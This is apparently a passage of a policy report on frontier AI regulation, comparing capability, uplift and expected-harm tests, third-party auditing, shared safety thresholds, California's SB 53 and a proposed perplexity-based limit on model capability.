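Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publishing more information can't solve the problem, because much of the relevant evidence is legitimately confidential. They want independent auditors to see this evidence and publish conclusions that others can rely on. They propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and mostly concerns a particular system. At the second, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company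 as a whole. The fourth would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and say the top two are not yet feasible.

METR's study at Anthropic shows the limits of such access, because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. SB 53 likewise lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe the redactions and keep the originals for five years.

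Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits can also go out of date within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and software. They propose that a finding should expire automatically when its assumptions no longer hold. They also want a separate body to supervise the auditors, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Even a perfect audit would provide only some of the information needed to estimate expected harm. For example, an auditor can measure how often impostors pass a company's identity checks, but not how many criminals would try.

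### The three tests compared

| Question | Capability | Uplift | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders check it before release? | Yes, with access to the model | Rarely in time | They can check the arithmetic but few of the inputs |
| How much discretion does it leave? | Least, once the test is fixed | Some, over participants and baseline | Most |
| How could a company game it? | Test with too little effort | Run a small trial or pick a lenient baseline | Choose favourable estimates |
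| How long does the evidence take? | Hours to weeks for an existing test | Months, or over a year with preparation | Weeks to estimate, years to confirm |
| Does it credit safeguards and limited access? | Not by itself | Safeguards, if participants use the protected model | Both |
| Does it miss unforeseen harms? | Less often, if the tests are broad | Usually, outside the chosen task | Yes, unless a scenario includes them |

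Capability tests suit a release schedule best. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 before its developer published the weights. By contrast, four new frontier models came out during Active Site's eight-week laboratory trial. However, a good capability test can take a long time to build. AISI spent five months on its Zero Energy network. An estimate of expected harm can be quick to update for a new model, but it may never be confirmed, since even ten years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the risk was low.

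A regulator can limit some kinds of gaming by fixing the method in advance. For capability, the rule should specify the computing budget, which made a large difference to Claude Opus 4.6's results on AISI's simulated network. For uplift, it could set a minimum number of participants. It is harder to prevent a company from choosing convenient estimates of harm. In the earlier example, assuming 100 attempted attacks instead of 1,000 turned a fail into a pass.

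A fixed test still leaves the developer discretion if the threshold is vague. Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not reached its biology threshold, although it admitted that the model did meet the threshold on a very literal reading of the text.

Of the three criteria, expected harm accounts best for safeguards and access. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 is a filtered public service and Mythos 5 is an unfiltered model for vetted partners. A legal ban based only on capability measured without safeguards would have treated them alike. But the credit a company gets for its safeguards may depend on guesses, such as Anterola and colleagues' assumption about how well vetting works. A rule can also combine capability and expected harm, as in OpenAI's framework, where a model that reaches the High capability level triggers a review of its safeguards.

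All three tests can miss harms that nobody thought to look for. Broad capability testing is the most likely to reveal them, as when Anthropic noticed Mythos Preview's hacking ability even though its policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. A trial can also reveal unexpected harms. In Yu and colleagues' cybersecurity study, people with a model were much more likely to attack machines outside the permitted area, but the researchers found this only because they tracked it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored most companies near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

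Who bears the burden of proof depends more on how a rule is worded than on which test it uses. Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Amazon's criteria require a statistically significant gain before a model counts as exceeding the threshold, so uncertainty favours release. The burden matters most for expected harm, where uncertainty is greatest. Nobody has produced a well-supported estimate for sophisticated biological attacks, so whoever had to prove that the expected harm was above or below a limit would probably fail.

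This also helps explain why SB 53 is much easier to enforce than SB 1047 would have been. The state mainly has to show that a company broke its own rules or a reporting duty, whereas under SB 1047 it would have had to persuade a court that a risk was unreasonable. New York's lawmakers also relaxed the required link to harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the law no longer asks whether the harm was a likely result of what the developer did, or whether the developer played a substantial part in causing it. A material contribution is now enough to meet the definition.

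SB 53 shifts the burden of proof to the developer in disputes about retaliation, but no similar rule requires the developer to prove that a model is safe. Once a whistleblower shows that speaking up contributed to their punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

### A common minimum threshold

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a minimum threshold for all companies and a shared way of measuring it. Companies could still set stricter limits. Expected harm would guide where to set the minimum for misuse, but a capability test would trigger the extra safeguards, so companies would not have to calculate expected harm before every release.

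The method works better for cybersecurity and automated research than for biology. Anterola and colleagues think that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's critical level for cybersecurity describe roughly the same harm, so a shared threshold is feasible. OpenAI's Critical level has no equivalent at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. For automated research, they would measure the past trend in AI progress and check whether a new model breaks it. This approach fits the wording all three companies use. They found too little evidence to set a minimum for biology.

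Outsiders could already run the cyber test, but Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could enforce the result. Enforcement would require an oversight body with the power to demand audits and penalise companies whose claims about safeguards prove false. SB 53 isn't enough, because it penalises companies for breaking their own frameworks, not for missing a shared standard. Anterola and colleagues suggest building on the EU Code or a successor to SB 53.

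A lower legal limit would also require companies to control access more strictly. With Anterola and colleagues' central figures, lowering the limit from $1 billion to $500 million, the amount in SB 1047, would halve the acceptable exposure to about 0.74% of the public level. Because these estimates are rough, a law would be easier to defend if it specified the capability test and the audit evidence and left such percentages to further research.

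If the law set a shared minimum test, companies would gain much less from vague promises, since they would have to pass it whatever their own frameworks said. But every developer would know the test and could train its models to pass it, and the test could soon become too easy, as earlier hacking tests have. The law should therefore let a designated body replace the test quickly. SB 53 requires only a yearly review of which models and developers it covers, and a yearly schedule would be too slow for replacing tests.

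### The dispute over capability limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the limits would change over time and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

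To calculate perplexity, testers give a model a text and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A lower score is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

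Perplexity is practical as a limit because it takes little compute to calculate, and a regulator could compare models from different companies on the same unpublished text. It also improves gradually, whereas many hacking tests go from too hard to too easy within a few model generations. But it measures general capability and has no direct connection to any harm, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in their ability to attack a network.

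Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Test results support the first objection. Running Opus 4.6 with better supporting software more than doubled its result on one of Anthropic's research tasks without changing its weights, so its perplexity would have stayed the same.

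Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. Such training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. The objection is weaker if perplexity only determines which models need closer examination. SB 53 already uses training compute, another indirect measure, for a similar purpose. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

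Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, focused more on who should have the power to decide. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also published on 30 November, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. The government could block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

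These powers would go well beyond SB 53 and would apply before there is a model to release. Regulators would need a standard for deciding which training was too risky. Two states have tried an "unreasonable risk" standard, but California's governor vetoed it and New York replaced it before it took effect. Without a clear standard, companies could face decisions like the one in June, when the US government restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without giving Anthropic details of its security concern.

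David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The concern is reasonable, although Anthropic's interest in the outcome doesn't make its proposal wrong. The concern also applies to some criteria more than others. A small developer could probably afford a standard network test, since a successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra typically cost $168. Supporting resident evaluators and defending a long estimate of expected harm would be much harder. Lawmakers could exempt small companies, as SB 53 does from most of its duties, but according to the law's own findings, their models may one day pose catastrophic risks too.
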